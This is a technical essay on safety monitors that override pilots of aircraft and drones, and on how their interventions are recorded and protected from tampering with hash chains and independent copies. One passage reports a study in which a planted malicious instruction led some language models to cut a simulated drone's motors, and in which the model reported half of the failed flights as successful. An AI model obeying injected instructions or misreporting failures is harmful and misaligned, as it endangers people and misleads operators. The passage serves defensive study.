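After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and the FAA ordered them to add instructions for stopping the unwanted trim, but this did not prevent a second crash. On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew used the cut-out switches, but these also disabled the electric trim they needed to raise the nose, and at high speed they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. The recorder shows that the electric trim later came back on and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died.

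Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if the readings differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA approved the changes in November 2020.

### Adding a safety pilot and an off switch

The cut-out switches show that an off switch can create its own hazard. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for such hazards in a hypothetical flight test in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. A neural network would fly a jet into formation with a crewed aircraft, and a safety filter would correct any command that would bring the two too close or take the jet across a geofence. A separate envelope monitor would pass control to a safety pilot aboard the jet if it exceeded a limit, such as maximum g-force.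 The safety pilot could take over at any time, and either the pilot or a test engineer could switch off the filter.

The researchers went through the commands and status messages passing between these parts. They considered what would happen if each one came in the wrong situation, failed to come, came too early or late, or lasted the wrong length of time. They found several unsafe interactions:

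- Someone switches the filter off, the jet comes too close to the other aircraft, and someone switches the filter back on. It may then be unable to provide a safe command. The proposed remedy is for the cockpit interface to check the situation and warn the crew before they switch it on.
- The envelope monitor passes control to the pilot, but the display does not show it. The pilot does not realise that they have to fly, and the jet may go out of control.
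- The filter avoids a collision with a manoeuvre so sharp that it breaks the envelope monitor's limits. That could hand the jet to the pilot in the middle of the manoeuvre, so the filter has to work within those limits.
- The pilot expects the filter to keep the jet out of the other aircraft's turbulent wake, which it was not designed to do.

The proposed response to many faults is to give the safety pilot control. That is reasonable in this test because the pilot is aboard, can see the other aircraft and is waiting to take over, unlike a pilot watching six drones from the ground. The analysis does not estimate how likely these failures are, and many of its requirements are at an early stage.

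The first of these hazards could easily affect the helipad drone. If the hospital asks for an urgent delivery to the helipad, the remote pilot might switch the geofence off to allow it. If the pilot then switches it back on while the drone is still above the helipad, the monitor detects that the drone is already across the boundary. If the owner has chosen a power cut as the response, the drone falls onto the helipad.

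### Drones that check or refuse commands

A drone can also check a command before carrying it out. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) treats everything an operator says, gestures or selects on a screen as a request. Each request maps to a small movement, for example up to 1 m sideways or 0.5 m upwards. The software first checks that it has understood the request with enough confidence, then predicts the drone's path and checks the distance to terrain and other drones. If the full movement is unsafe, the software shortens it step by step until it is safe, and rejects it if no safe version exists. It keeps checking during the movement and can stop the drone in a hover.

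The drone must also stay within a set distance of an anchor point, for example 5 m. But each new command moves the anchor to the drone's current position, so 20 requests to go right could take it 20 m. As with MCAS, limiting each action does not limit the total, so the drone still needs the geofence and terrain checks. An operator who asks for 1 m and gets 40 cm may also blame the wind and ask again, unless the drone reports that it shortened the move.

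Nelson and colleagues tested an early version on a simple simulated drone, where it stopped or shortened commanded movements when obstacles appeared. The model does not yet account for wind, satellite position errors or communication delays, so the test offers evidence that the logic works but little more.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested command refusals on a real drone. A large language model turns a person's request into flight commands, and a server on the ground checks each command against limits on height, speed and position before sending it to the drone. During one flight in an outdoor netted cage, a script commanded the drone to fly to a target 30 m outside the geofence. The server refused the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally.

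This was a small test. The command came from a script instead of a person, and the net would have stopped the drone anyway. The simulations provide better evidence. In 110 trials, language models received an order to fly to a point 50 km away, outside the permitted zone. They declined in 48 trials, and in the other 62 they issued the command and the server rejected it. With an older server that had no geofence, the simulated drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

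A weaker safeguard, in which the server required the language model to send back a one-time code before cutting the motors, failed in simulation. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the model's input, some models sent back the code and cut the simulated drone's motors. Ramos Silva and Burke recommend a confirmation that the model cannot give, such as a button for the operator. An "are you sure?" message may similarly fail to stop a confused pilot, because the person who made the mistake is also the one checking it.

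The server never requires a code for an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. This is sensible, since wrongly refusing a landing could be much worse than allowing an unnecessary one. However, the server does not alert the operator when it refuses a command, and the language model's reports are unreliable. Of the 124 flights that failed across all the trials, including those on real drones, the model reported 62 to the operator as successful. The component that refuses a command therefore needs to notify the operator directly.

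The location of the check also matters, because a command from another ground station would bypass this server, whereas a geofence on the drone applies to commands from any station. The software could refuse to move the drone, and during the real flights a safety pilot could also stop the motors with a radio switch that worked independently of the server and the model.

### Who should have the last word

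The best argument for giving the pilot the final say is that a monitor can be wrong without signalling any uncertainty. The Lufthansa crew could see from their other instruments that the aircraft was not about to stall, while the protection relied on two frozen sensors. A human can also recognise a situation that the designers never considered. It also seems unfair to hold a pilot responsible for a flight while denying them the means to control it.

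The best argument for the monitor is that people are often least capable when it intervenes. The unconscious F-16 pilot is the extreme case. A disoriented pilot may be more dangerous, because they are awake and sure the recovery is a mistake. Remote pilots also respond slowly, as NASA's measurements showed.

Whether pilots should have a cancel button depends largely on how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose the monitor intervenes 1,000 times, 10 of them mistakenly, and pilots with a cancel button stop half of the mistaken interventions but also 2% of the necessary ones. If every wrong outcome is an accident, the button prevents 5 accidents and causes about 20. If 100 interventions are mistaken, it prevents 50 and causes 18. The button is therefore most valuable when the monitor is more likely to be wrong, such as when it is new or depends on a single sensor.

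The harm from a mistaken intervention also matters. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually spoils a training run, but an unnecessary nose-down command from MCAS close to the ground could kill everyone aboard. Designers can reduce that harm by limiting the total effect of repeated interventions, as Boeing eventually did.

The pilot's judgement also adds less if it rests on the same data as the monitor's. An airline pilot can look out of the window, but the helipad drone's remote pilot sees a map of the drone's reported position, so a 40 m error in that position misleads both the pilot and the monitor. A live camera view would give the pilot some independent evidence, though probably not enough to judge a braking distance.

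For the helipad geofence, the monitor should therefore override steering commands, but the pilot should always be able to order a hover or a landing. The pilot should also have a slower way to change the boundary. If the battery is failing and the only open ground lies just beyond the boundary, a rigid geofence could force the drone to land in a busy street. The pilot could mark a temporary landing area on the map and confirm it, and the monitor would then enforce the new boundary.

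## What a record of an intervention must contain

Suppose the monitor keeps the delivery drone out of the geofence, but a week later the hospital complains that a drone flew straight at its helipad. The company's engineers, and perhaps an accident investigator, will ask who or what commanded the turn, why the monitor intervened, how close the drone came and what the remote pilot knew. The drone's track shows only how close it came, so the intervention record needs a separate field for each of the other answers.

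### A sample record for the helipad geofence

In this example the drone approaches the geofence at 15 m/s, and the monitor takes control at a distance of 40 m. The recovery function brakes, backs the drone away and returns control at 70 m.

| Field | Entry | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Drone 4, override 1 of this flight, carried out | Was this a single correction or one of a series? |
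| Start | 14:32:07.4 UTC | What else was happening at that moment? |
| Original command | Fly to waypoint 14 at 15 m/s | What would the drone have done? |
| Source of the command | Navigation software; last pilot input at 13:29 | Did software or a person make the mistake? |
| Action instead | Brake at 4 m/s², then back away at 5 m/s | Did the drone do what the monitor ordered? |
| Rule | Helipad geofence, trigger at 40 m | Why did the monitor step in? |
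| Data behind the decision | 39.8 m from the geofence at 15.0 m/s; position error about 1.5 m | Was the danger real? |
| Safety margin | 4.2 m predicted; closest approach 3.1 m | Was this routine or nearly a failure? |
| Versions | Monitor 2.4.0; navigation software 5.2.1; geofence file of 30 November; route map of 12 October | Which other drones have the same fault? |
| Shown to the pilot | "Turn towards helipad blocked", with alarm, at 14:32:08.0 | Could the pilot have known? |
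| Acknowledgement | Pilot B at 14:32:20.1; no command sent | Did the pilot react, and how fast? |
| Return of control | To the navigation software at 14:32:25.7, 70 m from the geofence | What was flying the drone when it next turned? |

The original command and its source matter most for deciding who was at fault. A drone that stops short of a helipad and backs away leaves the same track whether the monitor overrode the software or an alert pilot braked. The version field must include the map, because the map was wrong here. If the company logs only software versions, its engineers will find nothing unusual about drone 4 and will not know which other drones to ground.

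The record should also keep the measurements behind a conclusion. If reflected satellite signals had shifted the measured position by 40 m, the drone might have been 80 m from the geofence, and the override would have been a nuisance intervention. A reader could not tell this from an entry that read only "geofence breach imminent". Autoland's "pilot incapacitation" message in Colorado likewise gave a conclusion without the measurements behind it.

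The predicted margin is 4.2 m, which is the 39.8 m available minus the 35.6 m the drone needs to stop from 15 m/s. The drone stopped 1.1 m closer to the geofence than predicted. A gust could explain one such difference, but if the drones stop a metre late in most of 100 overrides, the monitor's braking estimate is wrong and the engineers should correct it.

Ancel and colleagues express the margin to an obstacle as a percentage of the trigger distance:

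safety margin = (distance − trigger distance) ÷ trigger distance × 100%

The margin is 100% at twice the trigger distance, 0% at the trigger distance and −100% at a collision. On a NASA flight in March 2022, with a trigger distance of 15.24 m, the octocopter's margin fell to −69.65% when it was 4.6 m from a building in the test's virtual city. A percentage makes it easier to compare rules with different trigger distances, but it doesn't account for speed. A drone 40 m from the helipad geofence has 22.5 m to spare at 10 m/s and 4.4 m at 15 m/s, so the record must also include distance and speed.

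When several monitors are running, the record should include the recommendations that the system did not follow. At one point on the NASA flight, the crash-risk estimate called for a landing, the building monitor for a hover, and the Safeguard geofence system for a hover and then a landing. The system chose to land. Later, only the crash-risk estimate called for a landing, and it did so because of the battery estimate that still needed calibration. An engineer who saw only the word "land" at both points could not tell that the second decision, unlike the first, rested entirely on a doubtful reading.

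The sample record includes the words "carried out" because some systems log interventions that they never make. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2015 flight test in which an automatic air-collision system only recorded when it would have started a recovery, while a safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. If such a log had no field for this, a reader could mistake it for a list of recoveries that the jet flew.

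All the times must also come from clocks that agree. PX4 and ArduPilot count microseconds since the system started, while a ground station normally uses the time of day. If the ground station's clock were two seconds slow, the alert in the sample record would appear to have reached the pilot 1.4 s before the override that caused it. The aircraft and the ground station can both use the accurate time from satellite navigation to align their logs.

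### What existing recorders capture

EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, specifies the minimum performance of the crash-protected flight recorders that airliners carry. Its *ED-112A* (2013) covers flight data, cockpit audio, images and data-link messages. The next revision, *ED-112B* (2023), addresses recording what the electronic displays showed the crew and which switches and selectors they operated. This helps fill two of the hardest fields in an intervention record, what the pilot saw and how the pilot responded.

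A recorder of this kind mostly stores signals, so investigators usually have to work out which rule fired by comparing the signals with the software's design. They also have to calculate the remaining margin and look up the software version elsewhere. The standard is also written for aircraft with the crew on board. A remote pilot's screen and switches are on the ground, so a recorder in the aircraft can capture their states only if the ground station transmits them.

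Smaller aircraft can carry lighter recorders built to EUROCAE's *ED-155* (2009), which covers the same kinds of data but stores them in a robust rather than crash-protected medium. The UK CAA's *AMC1 CAT.IDE.A.191 Lightweight flight recorder* lists 13 parameters that such a recorder should store if it records flight data: pitch, roll, heading, latitude, longitude, estimated position error, altitude, time, ground speed, track and acceleration along three axes. From these, an investigator of the helipad event could tell where and when the drone stopped, but not why. The updated standard, EUROCAE's *ED-155A* (2025), deals with electrically powered aircraft, data transmission and crew interactions, which brings it closer to what drones need.

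Drone autopilots keep much richer logs. PX4's *VehicleStatus (UORB message)* describes a status message that records both the mode the user selected and the mode that is active, so a failsafe that overrides the pilot shows up as a mismatch between the two. The message also flags when a failsafe is active and when the pilot has taken over from one. It has no field for what triggered the failsafe, so an engineer must look for that elsewhere in the log. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, the log file also records the software version, the initial settings and any changes to them during the flight.

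ArduPilot's logs come closer to an intervention record. *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists more than 50 numbered reasons for a change of flight mode. Reason 10, a fence breach, marks the start of an intervention, and reason 43, a return to the previous mode afterwards, marks its end. For each command that arrives over the data link, the log also records which system sent it and how the autopilot replied. This identifies the ground station but not the person operating it.

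ArduPilot's fence error codes distinguish between a height limit, a circle and a polygon, but they don't identify the specific fence. If a town has 40 polygon geofences, the code alone doesn't show that the drone breached the one around the helipad. ArduPilot also logs the corner points of every loaded fence, so an engineer can find the right one by comparing them with the drone's position.

Ground-station logs contain what the aircraft sent by radio. In MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use to communicate with the ground, the regular "heartbeat" message includes the flight mode and system status but not the reason for a change of mode. A separate text message may give the reason. The log is blank for any period when the link was lost. A message in the log proves that the ground computer received it, but not that the pilot saw it, because another window may have been covering it.

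| Field | 13-parameter list | PX4 log | ArduPilot log | Ground-station log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original command and source | Missing | Mode the user selected | Command and sending system | Commands from that station |
| Action instead | Motion only | Active mode and motion | New mode and motion | Mode and motion, if received |
| Rule | Missing | Not in the status message | Type of failsafe or fence | Only if a text message names it |
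| Safety margin | Missing | Not in the status message | For one obstacle-avoidance function | Usually missing |
| Versions | Missing | Software and settings | Software and settings | Depends on the telemetry |
| Shown to the pilot | Missing | Missing | Text messages, but not the screen | Messages received, but not the screen |
| Acknowledgement | Missing | Only whether the pilot took over | Only later commands | Only later commands |
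| Return of control | Missing | Time the new mode began | Time and reason | Time, if received |

The gaps are worst for the two fields about the remote pilot, and these fields matter most if someone later blames the pilot. An autopilot cannot fill them by itself, so the ground station has to log what it displayed and which buttons the pilot pressed, and the company has to combine that log with the aircraft's. The remaining gaps are easier to close, since PX4's *Logging* explains that the logger can store any of the autopilot's internal messages, including ones developers add.

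### How overrides escape notice

Pilots often mistake an override for a malfunction. ArduPilot's *Diagnosing some common problems using Logs* notes that a failsafe is often the cause when a user complains that the drone stopped responding, and it suggests filtering the log for error messages. This works for a failsafe that leaves an error message or changes the flight mode, but it will not find a monitor that replaces a command for a fraction of a second without changing the mode.

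Such a short override can also fall between two samples. A log that stores the monitor's state once a second has an 80% chance of missing an override that lasts 0.2 s. If the drone makes three such overrides at unrelated moments, the log has a 51% chance of missing all three.

Sampling five times a second would guarantee at least one sample during a 0.2 s override, but from a single sample an engineer could tell only that the override lasted less than 0.4 s. At 50 samples a second, the same override would produce about 10 samples, and the engineer could measure its length to within about 0.02 s.

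A counter is a simpler remedy. PX4's status message counts how often the drone has lost its ground station, so a sample taken after the link has recovered still shows that it was lost. Skybrush's *ArduCopter show-specific log messages*, for drone light shows, includes a similar count of geofence breaches and separates a breach from the action taken in response. If a monitor's override counter goes from 2 to 5 between samples one second apart, three overrides occurred in that second, although the log does not show exactly when.

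Logs can also have gaps. PX4 reports that most of the memory cards its developers tested pause for several tenths of a second, several times a minute, and that data is lost if the buffer fills up during a pause. The file format includes a marker that records the length of each gap. An engineer who finds a marker for a 300 ms gap near the helipad knows that an override could have happened there. Without the marker, the gap would look like uneventful flight.

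A safety filter may change a command without producing a distinct event, so the log must contain both the command the filter received and the command it sent. The difference between them is the correction. Engineers also have to check whether the software calculates its "desired" speed before or after the filter acts, since a value calculated afterwards will show no correction.

A simple rule could open an event when the correction passes 1 m/s and close it when the correction has stayed below 0.5 m/s for two seconds. The lower closing value prevents one long correction from being recorded as 20 short events. But if the navigation software keeps steering the drone sideways towards the helipad at 0.4 m/s while it flies along the geofence, and the filter cancels this for a full minute, no event is recorded because the correction never reaches 1 m/s.

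A running total catches this case:

total correction = sum of (size of correction × time step)

After a minute the total is 0.4 × 60, or 24 m, which is roughly how far the software would have taken the drone towards the helipad. The sum must use the size of each correction regardless of direction. Otherwise, a filter that pushes the drone alternately left and right would have a total near zero. The sum must also ignore tiny corrections, because a rounding error of 0.02 m/s adds up to 72 m in an hour.

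### Recording everything or only events

Continuous recording takes little memory. Forty signals of 4 bytes each, stored 50 times a second, make 8,000 bytes a second, or 28.8 MB an hour. The way the file groups the signals can affect its size more than their number does. In PX4's format, each message carries 13 bytes of header, identifier and timestamp. If all 40 signals share one message, these 13 bytes add 8%. If each signal has its own message, the total rises to 122 MB an hour.

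PX4's default log is larger still, at about 50 KB a second or 180 MB an hour. The default settings leave around 6 GB for logs on an 8 GB card, enough for 33 hours. A drone that flies six hours a day would fill that in less than six days, and PX4 would then start deleting the oldest logs. The hospital complained a week after the event, and by then the log would be gone unless the company had copied it. At 28.8 MB an hour, the same space would last almost five weeks. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* says that some flight controllers without a card have only about 16 MB of log memory, which would hold 33 minutes at that rate.

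An event log is far smaller. If a record like the helipad sample takes 1,000 bytes and a drone has 10 interventions an hour, the log needs 10 KB an hour. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as an event. The log will have no entry when a geofence monitor fails to intervene or when a filter's corrections stay below the threshold. Engineers need the continuous data to find these failures and to check whether the interventions that did occur were necessary.

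Some designs combine continuous and event recording. ArduPilot lets a pilot pause the continuous data with a switch, for example to save memory, while the log still records events, mode changes and warnings. A better compromise for small memories is to hold the latest data in a temporary buffer and save the 30 s before and the 30 s after each event. The earlier data is essential because the faulty turn precedes the override. At 8,000 bytes a second, each event takes 480 KB, and 10 events an hour take 4.8 MB.

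Even that saving is unnecessary for most drones, because memory cards are cheap. The aircraft can store everything and send only the event records by radio during the flight, since radio bandwidth is more limited than storage. PX4 can transmit its full log live, but each drone then needs a link of about 50 KB a second, such as Wi-Fi.

By default, both autopilots start logging only when the pilot arms the motors. An automatic check that blocks arming may therefore leave no entry in the log. ArduPilot has a setting to log from power-on, which its manual recommends for investigating such failures to arm.

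### Telling the remote pilot at once

Besides a complete log, a pilot needs information during the flight, while there is still time to prevent the next override. Hook and Skoog's design for a larger drone has outputs for voice, sound, lighting and the ground station. Reporting what the monitor observes, as on NASA's octocopter, can also let the pilot see a problem developing before the monitor acts.

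Announcing every correction would soon overwhelm the pilot. If 20 drones each make 20 small corrections an hour, the pilot gets 400 alerts, one every nine seconds. In NASA's simulation, drone pilots with five aircraft took about 15 seconds on average to respond to an alert. If only one correction in 20 raised an alert, the pilot would have three minutes for each alert.

For the helipad drone, the ground station could show the first override as a silent note beside the drone's name, sound an alarm for a second at the same geofence, and start the handover at the third. Repeats should update the existing alert ("3 corrections at helipad") instead of opening a new one. If several drones report the same geofence within a few minutes, a single alert for all of them would lead the pilot to check the map much sooner than separate alarms would.

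The sample record shows an alarm on the first override, which would suit a company that expects geofence overrides to be rare. Under any alert policy, the record should note when the ground station deliberately suppressed an alert. Otherwise an investigator who finds no alert cannot tell whether the ground station suppressed it, the link dropped it or the ground station failed. If the link was down during the override, the alert should still arrive later, with the time of the override, so that the pilot does not mistake it for a new event.

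An acknowledgement is weak evidence that the pilot understood the alert, because it proves only that someone pressed a button. A pilot who presses it 0.4 s after the alarm has probably just silenced the noise. If the record stores the display time and the press time separately, an investigator can judge whether this happened. A command that fits the problem, such as a new route around the helipad, is much better evidence.

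Alert thresholds can also hide a pattern across a fleet. If 30 drones with the same faulty map each make one small correction near the helipad in a day, none of them may trigger an alarm. A daily list of all overrides, sorted by place and rule, would group the 30 entries together, so an engineer could correct the map before the next morning's flights.

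## How records are kept complete and unaltered

A daily list of overrides would not reveal the faulty map if the drones had never recorded their corrections near the helipad. A record can also be wrong when the drone writes it, and it can later disappear or be changed by someone.

| Failure | Example at the helipad | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The monitor brakes the drone, but the logger skips the entry | Comparison with an independent record |
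| Lost | The drone falls into a river with its memory card | A copy on the ground |
| Changed later | Someone edits a closest approach from 1.2 m to 4.2 m | A hash chain, with its latest digest stored elsewhere |
| False when written | Reflected satellite signals shift the position by 40 m | A different type of sensor |

### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number called a digest. The same data always give the same digest, and even a small change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each digest depends on both the new entry and the previous digest. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, a study of software that logs decisions about AI agents, gives this formula:

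digest of entry i = SHA-256(digest of entry i − 1, followed by entry i)

SHA-256 is a common hash function, but a much weaker one is enough to show the principle. This one multiplies the previous digest by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. In this example, the chain starts from 10, and the entries are three closest approaches to the geofence, in tenths of a metre.

| Entry | Original value | Original digest | Altered value | Recalculated digest |
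|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 61 | 31 | 61 |
| 2 | 12 | 95 | 42 | 25 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 20 |

If someone changes entry 2 from 12 to 42, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 25 where the log has 95. If the forger also changes the 95 to 25, the auditor gets 20 for entry 3, where the log has 30. Changing that 30 to 20 makes the whole chain consistent again, and then only a copy of the original 30, kept where the forger cannot reach it, would reveal the change. With this toy function, a forger could also change 12 to 112 without altering any digest, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

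Digital signatures make the chain harder to rewrite. The drone signs each digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Rewriting the chain produces new digests that only someone with the private key can sign, so a company that holds the key could still rewrite it.

In a Merkle tree, the computer hashes every entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the company needs only 20 other digests, or 640 bytes. It could therefore prove to the hospital that an override record belongs to that day's log without handing over other customers' flight records. *DroneXNFT* (2024) proposes Merkle trees for drone flight data. The hashing takes little time or memory. The system in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT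 Edge Environments* (2026) handles more than 130,000 entries a second in under 5 MB of memory.

### Why an intact chain can be incomplete

If someone deletes entry 3 together with its digest, the other digests, 61 and 95, still match the remaining entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, points out that the result looks just like a log that was always shorter. The remedy is to store the latest digest and the number of entries elsewhere at regular intervals, as a checkpoint. Entries added after the last checkpoint are still unprotected, according to *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026). If a drone sends a checkpoint every 10 s, someone could cut up to 10 s from the end of its log, which might be the seconds before a crash. An extra checkpoint right after each override would protect the most important entries.

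A chain can also lose its latest entries by accident. Shaw repeatedly crashed a database that confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Over five runs, seven confirmed decisions disappeared, yet every chain still passed its check. Shaw's main design avoids this by storing each decision before releasing it. In 70 runs covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, no released decision was missing from the record.

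A drone's safety monitor cannot follow Shaw's rule of storing a record before acting, because it has to brake even when it cannot write. If the memory card pauses for 0.3 s, a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 4.5 m, which is more than the 4.2 m margin in the sample record. The monitor should therefore act first and write as soon as it can. Shaw's rule suits slower actions, such as moving a geofence, which the ground station could delay until it has stored a record.

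Missing entries are harder to detect when the software never created them. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) reports that 85.6% of log events were missing from one real drone flight with two extra logging options switched on. The drone had a slow processor, and autopilots give log writing a low priority so that it does not delay the flight controls. A hash chain check would not have detected the missing events, because the chain would have covered only the entries that were written.

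Sequence numbers can reveal missing log entries, but only if the monitor numbers each event as it happens. If the log then contains events 1, 2 and 4, event 3 is missing. If the logger instead assigns numbers when it saves the entries, it will number those three events 1, 2 and 3, and the loss won't show.

If the last event is missing from the log, the event numbers have no gap. To cover this case, the monitor can write a "no intervention" entry every second with its count of overrides so far. If these entries stop, an engineer knows that the monitor or the logger failed. At 50 bytes each, the entries take 180 KB an hour. They do not help if a programming error lets the monitor brake the drone without counting an override.

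### Recorders and copies outside the software's control

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs an AI coding agent and records what it does. They made the software write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the AI model in half and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The software's own hash chain passed its check all 28 times.

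A separate recorder gives investigators a second record to compare with the software's log. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a rugged "ethical black box" for robots that continuously stores sensor inputs, commands to the motors and the robot's internal status. On the delivery drone, such a recorder could have its own power supply and directly read the signals between the navigation software, the monitor and the motors. It would then capture the braking command even if the monitor created no event. A recorder that stored only the messages the autopilot sent it would have the same gaps as the autopilot's log.

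Any recorder on board can be lost with the drone. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023), which covers drone flights after Hurricane Ian in Florida, describes a drone that lost power while mapping Fort Myers Beach. The team could not recover the drone or its mission data. Another drone hit an overhead obstacle indoors, but the team recovered it and its data.

Sending data to the ground during the flight reduces this risk. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a device that calculates two digests for each log entry and sends digests to an outside "notary", using little memory. But digests can only verify a log that still exists, which is another reason for a drone to send its event records by radio. If the drone loses its link and crashes before reconnecting, any unsent records will be lost.

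### Comparing commands with actions

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same flight and explaining every difference. It is the strongest check on silent overrides because it does not depend on the monitor to report them. For the helipad drone, it could work like this:

1. Align the clocks of the drone's log and the separate recorder.
2. Compare each command that entered the monitor with the command that left it.
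3. For each difference, look for a matching intervention record. If there is none, the difference may be a silent override.
4. For each intervention record, look for a matching difference. If there is none, the intervention may never have taken effect.

If no recorder captured both the commands entering the monitor and those leaving it, engineers can compare the recorded commands with the drone's track. This is less reliable, because a gust that pushes the drone 2 m sideways can look like a correction.

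Dai and colleagues found that reconciliation worked much better than careful reading. On one set of runs, comparing the agent software's records with a separate log in both directions caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. When people read altered records from another set without a second log, their majority verdict caught only 37% of them. The result may not carry over fully to drones because flight data are noisy and can't be matched exactly, as text messages can. A drone check therefore needs tolerances, which could hide small overrides.

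The comparison can also show where a command came from. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) notes that investigators may find a malicious command by comparing the ground station's log with the aircraft's. This works if an attacker sent the command from elsewhere, but not if an insider sent it from the ground station. When a drone turns into restricted airspace, *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) has investigators check first whether the pilot commanded the turn, then whether the remote control malfunctioned, and then whether part of the aircraft did. If a silent override caused the turn, they could spend a long time looking for a broken part.

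Some differences have innocent explanations. *Data Comets* (2020) describes a PX4 user who complained that when a drone lost radio contact, it landed instead of finishing its mission. The log contained only manual commands and no mission, so landing was the expected response.

Another way to check the log is to rerun the safety monitor on the recorded sensor data, using the same software version, settings and geofence file. Suppose the rerun produces a brake command at 14:32:07.4, but the log has no intervention at that time. If the motor data show that the drone braked, an override went unrecorded, but if the drone flew on, the monitor failed to intervene when it should have.

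A rerun needs nearly all the data that the monitor originally used, so it would not work if most events were missing from the log. Engineers also need a simulation to find out what would have happened without the override, because the later sensor data come from a drone that had already braked. Choi and colleagues estimate the wind and other outside disturbances separately from the effect of the motors, so that they can replay the same disturbances with different settings or software. They tested this on 1,194 simulated and real instances of attacks on drones and other vehicles, and report that it identified the causes without false positives. Their tool also saves space by recording less often when the vehicle's movement matches the tool's prediction. In one example it used 0.17 GB a day, compared with 4.04 GB for the built-in log.

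Passing any of these checks is weaker evidence than failing it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a single exception can disprove a claim about every action, while supporting the claim requires independent records that would reveal any exception. If a delivery company claims to log every override, one unrecorded override disproves the claim. Finding none supports it only if the second record covers every flight and every way software can change a command.

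### What tamper-evident logs cost on drones

*DASLog*, by Sarenche, Aghili and colleagues, describes a log for drones that carry medical goods and whose operator also controls the logging system. The log uses hash chains and a Merkle tree, and stores the resulting proofs on a private blockchain, a database that several computers maintain jointly so that none of them can secretly rewrite it. On a group of cloud servers, it processed up to 8,000 records a second, which would be enough for 160 drones sending 50 each. This figure measures the servers' capacity, not how much battery power the system would use on a drone.

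Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, in *AliDrone*, measured the load on a small computer of the kind a drone could carry. Their system signs satellite positions inside a protected part of the processor, where the drone's owner cannot read the private key. An auditor can then check whether the drone could have entered a no-fly zone between two signed positions. The drone has an alibi if:

distance to zone at first position + distance to zone at second position > top speed × time between positions

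The researchers used the US speed limit of 100 mph (44.7 m/s) as the drone's top speed. The helipad drone came within 3.1 m of the geofence. Near that point, the distances from two consecutive positions to the geofence add up to about 6.2 m, so the positions must be recorded less than 0.14 s apart to prove that the drone stayed out. The receiver updated only every 0.2 s, so the system could not have proved this. If the drone could be relied on not to exceed 20 m/s, the positions could be up to 0.31 s apart.

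| Signatures per second | Key length | Processor use | Estimated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 bits | 5.59% | 1.588 W |
| 3 | 2,048 bits | 16.81% | 1.608 W |
| 5 | 2,048 bits | Could not keep up | No figure |

In the power model that Liu and colleagues used, the idle computer draws 1.578 W, so signing adds at most 0.03 W, a tiny fraction of what the motors use. Processor time is a tighter limit. The signing program ran on one of four cores, and the 16.81% of the whole processor that it used is about two-thirds of a core. The system can reduce this work by signing less often when it is far from any zone. On a trip away from an airport, it needed 14 signed positions instead of 649. The researchers collected these positions by car, so they have not shown that the system works in flight. They also chose not to send the proofs live because this would drain the battery faster.

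Detailed logging can use more resources than protecting the log. Kim and colleagues recorded how the autopilot's program ran, to help find software errors after a crash. This produced 1.3 GB of data in 30 minutes, about 14 times PX4's default rate, but delayed the control tasks by an average of only 3.32% of their deadlines.

### False readings, crash damage and shared keys

Signing a position record does not ensure that the position is correct. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, which makes them open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues also warn that a dishonest owner could connect a device that generates fake positions, which the protected hardware would then sign. They recommend building the receiver into the hardware.

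Inside Unmanned Systems' *Japanese QZSS Authentication for Spoof-Proof Drone Delivery* describes a drone that can check whether navigation messages from Japan's satellites are genuine. The check protects against forged messages, but a genuine signal that bounces off a hospital wall would still pass it, even if the reflection caused a position error. A camera or a ground radar could reveal that error.

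Crash damage can leave too little data for any of these checks. Kim and colleagues assume that investigators can recover the complete log after a crash, which a fire or deep water could prevent. The copy on the ground would then contain only what the drone had sent.

The hardest case is an operator that holds the private key and every copy of the data, because it can write a new history and sign it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly notes that CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers, can show that a log is unchanged only to someone who trusts Amazon, so it doesn't help in a dispute with Amazon. Hardware can hide the key from the drone's owner, but people must then trust the manufacturer, which also has an interest in a favourable record if the dispute is about a faulty safety monitor.

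An outside checkpoint protects only what the operator submitted from later changes, so it cannot reveal an override that the operator left out beforehand. For an independent record, investigators need data that neither the operator nor the manufacturer writes, such as the hospital's security video or tracking data from an air traffic service. These could show that the drone flew toward the helipad and stopped, but not which software stopped it.

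## What aviation and AI rules require to be recorded

The delivery company could keep a full record of the override near the helipad, but the law may not require it to. Most aviation reporting rules apply once something has visibly gone wrong, which a successful override prevents. The drone that stopped 3.1 m from the geofence delivered its parcel late but caused no injury or damage.

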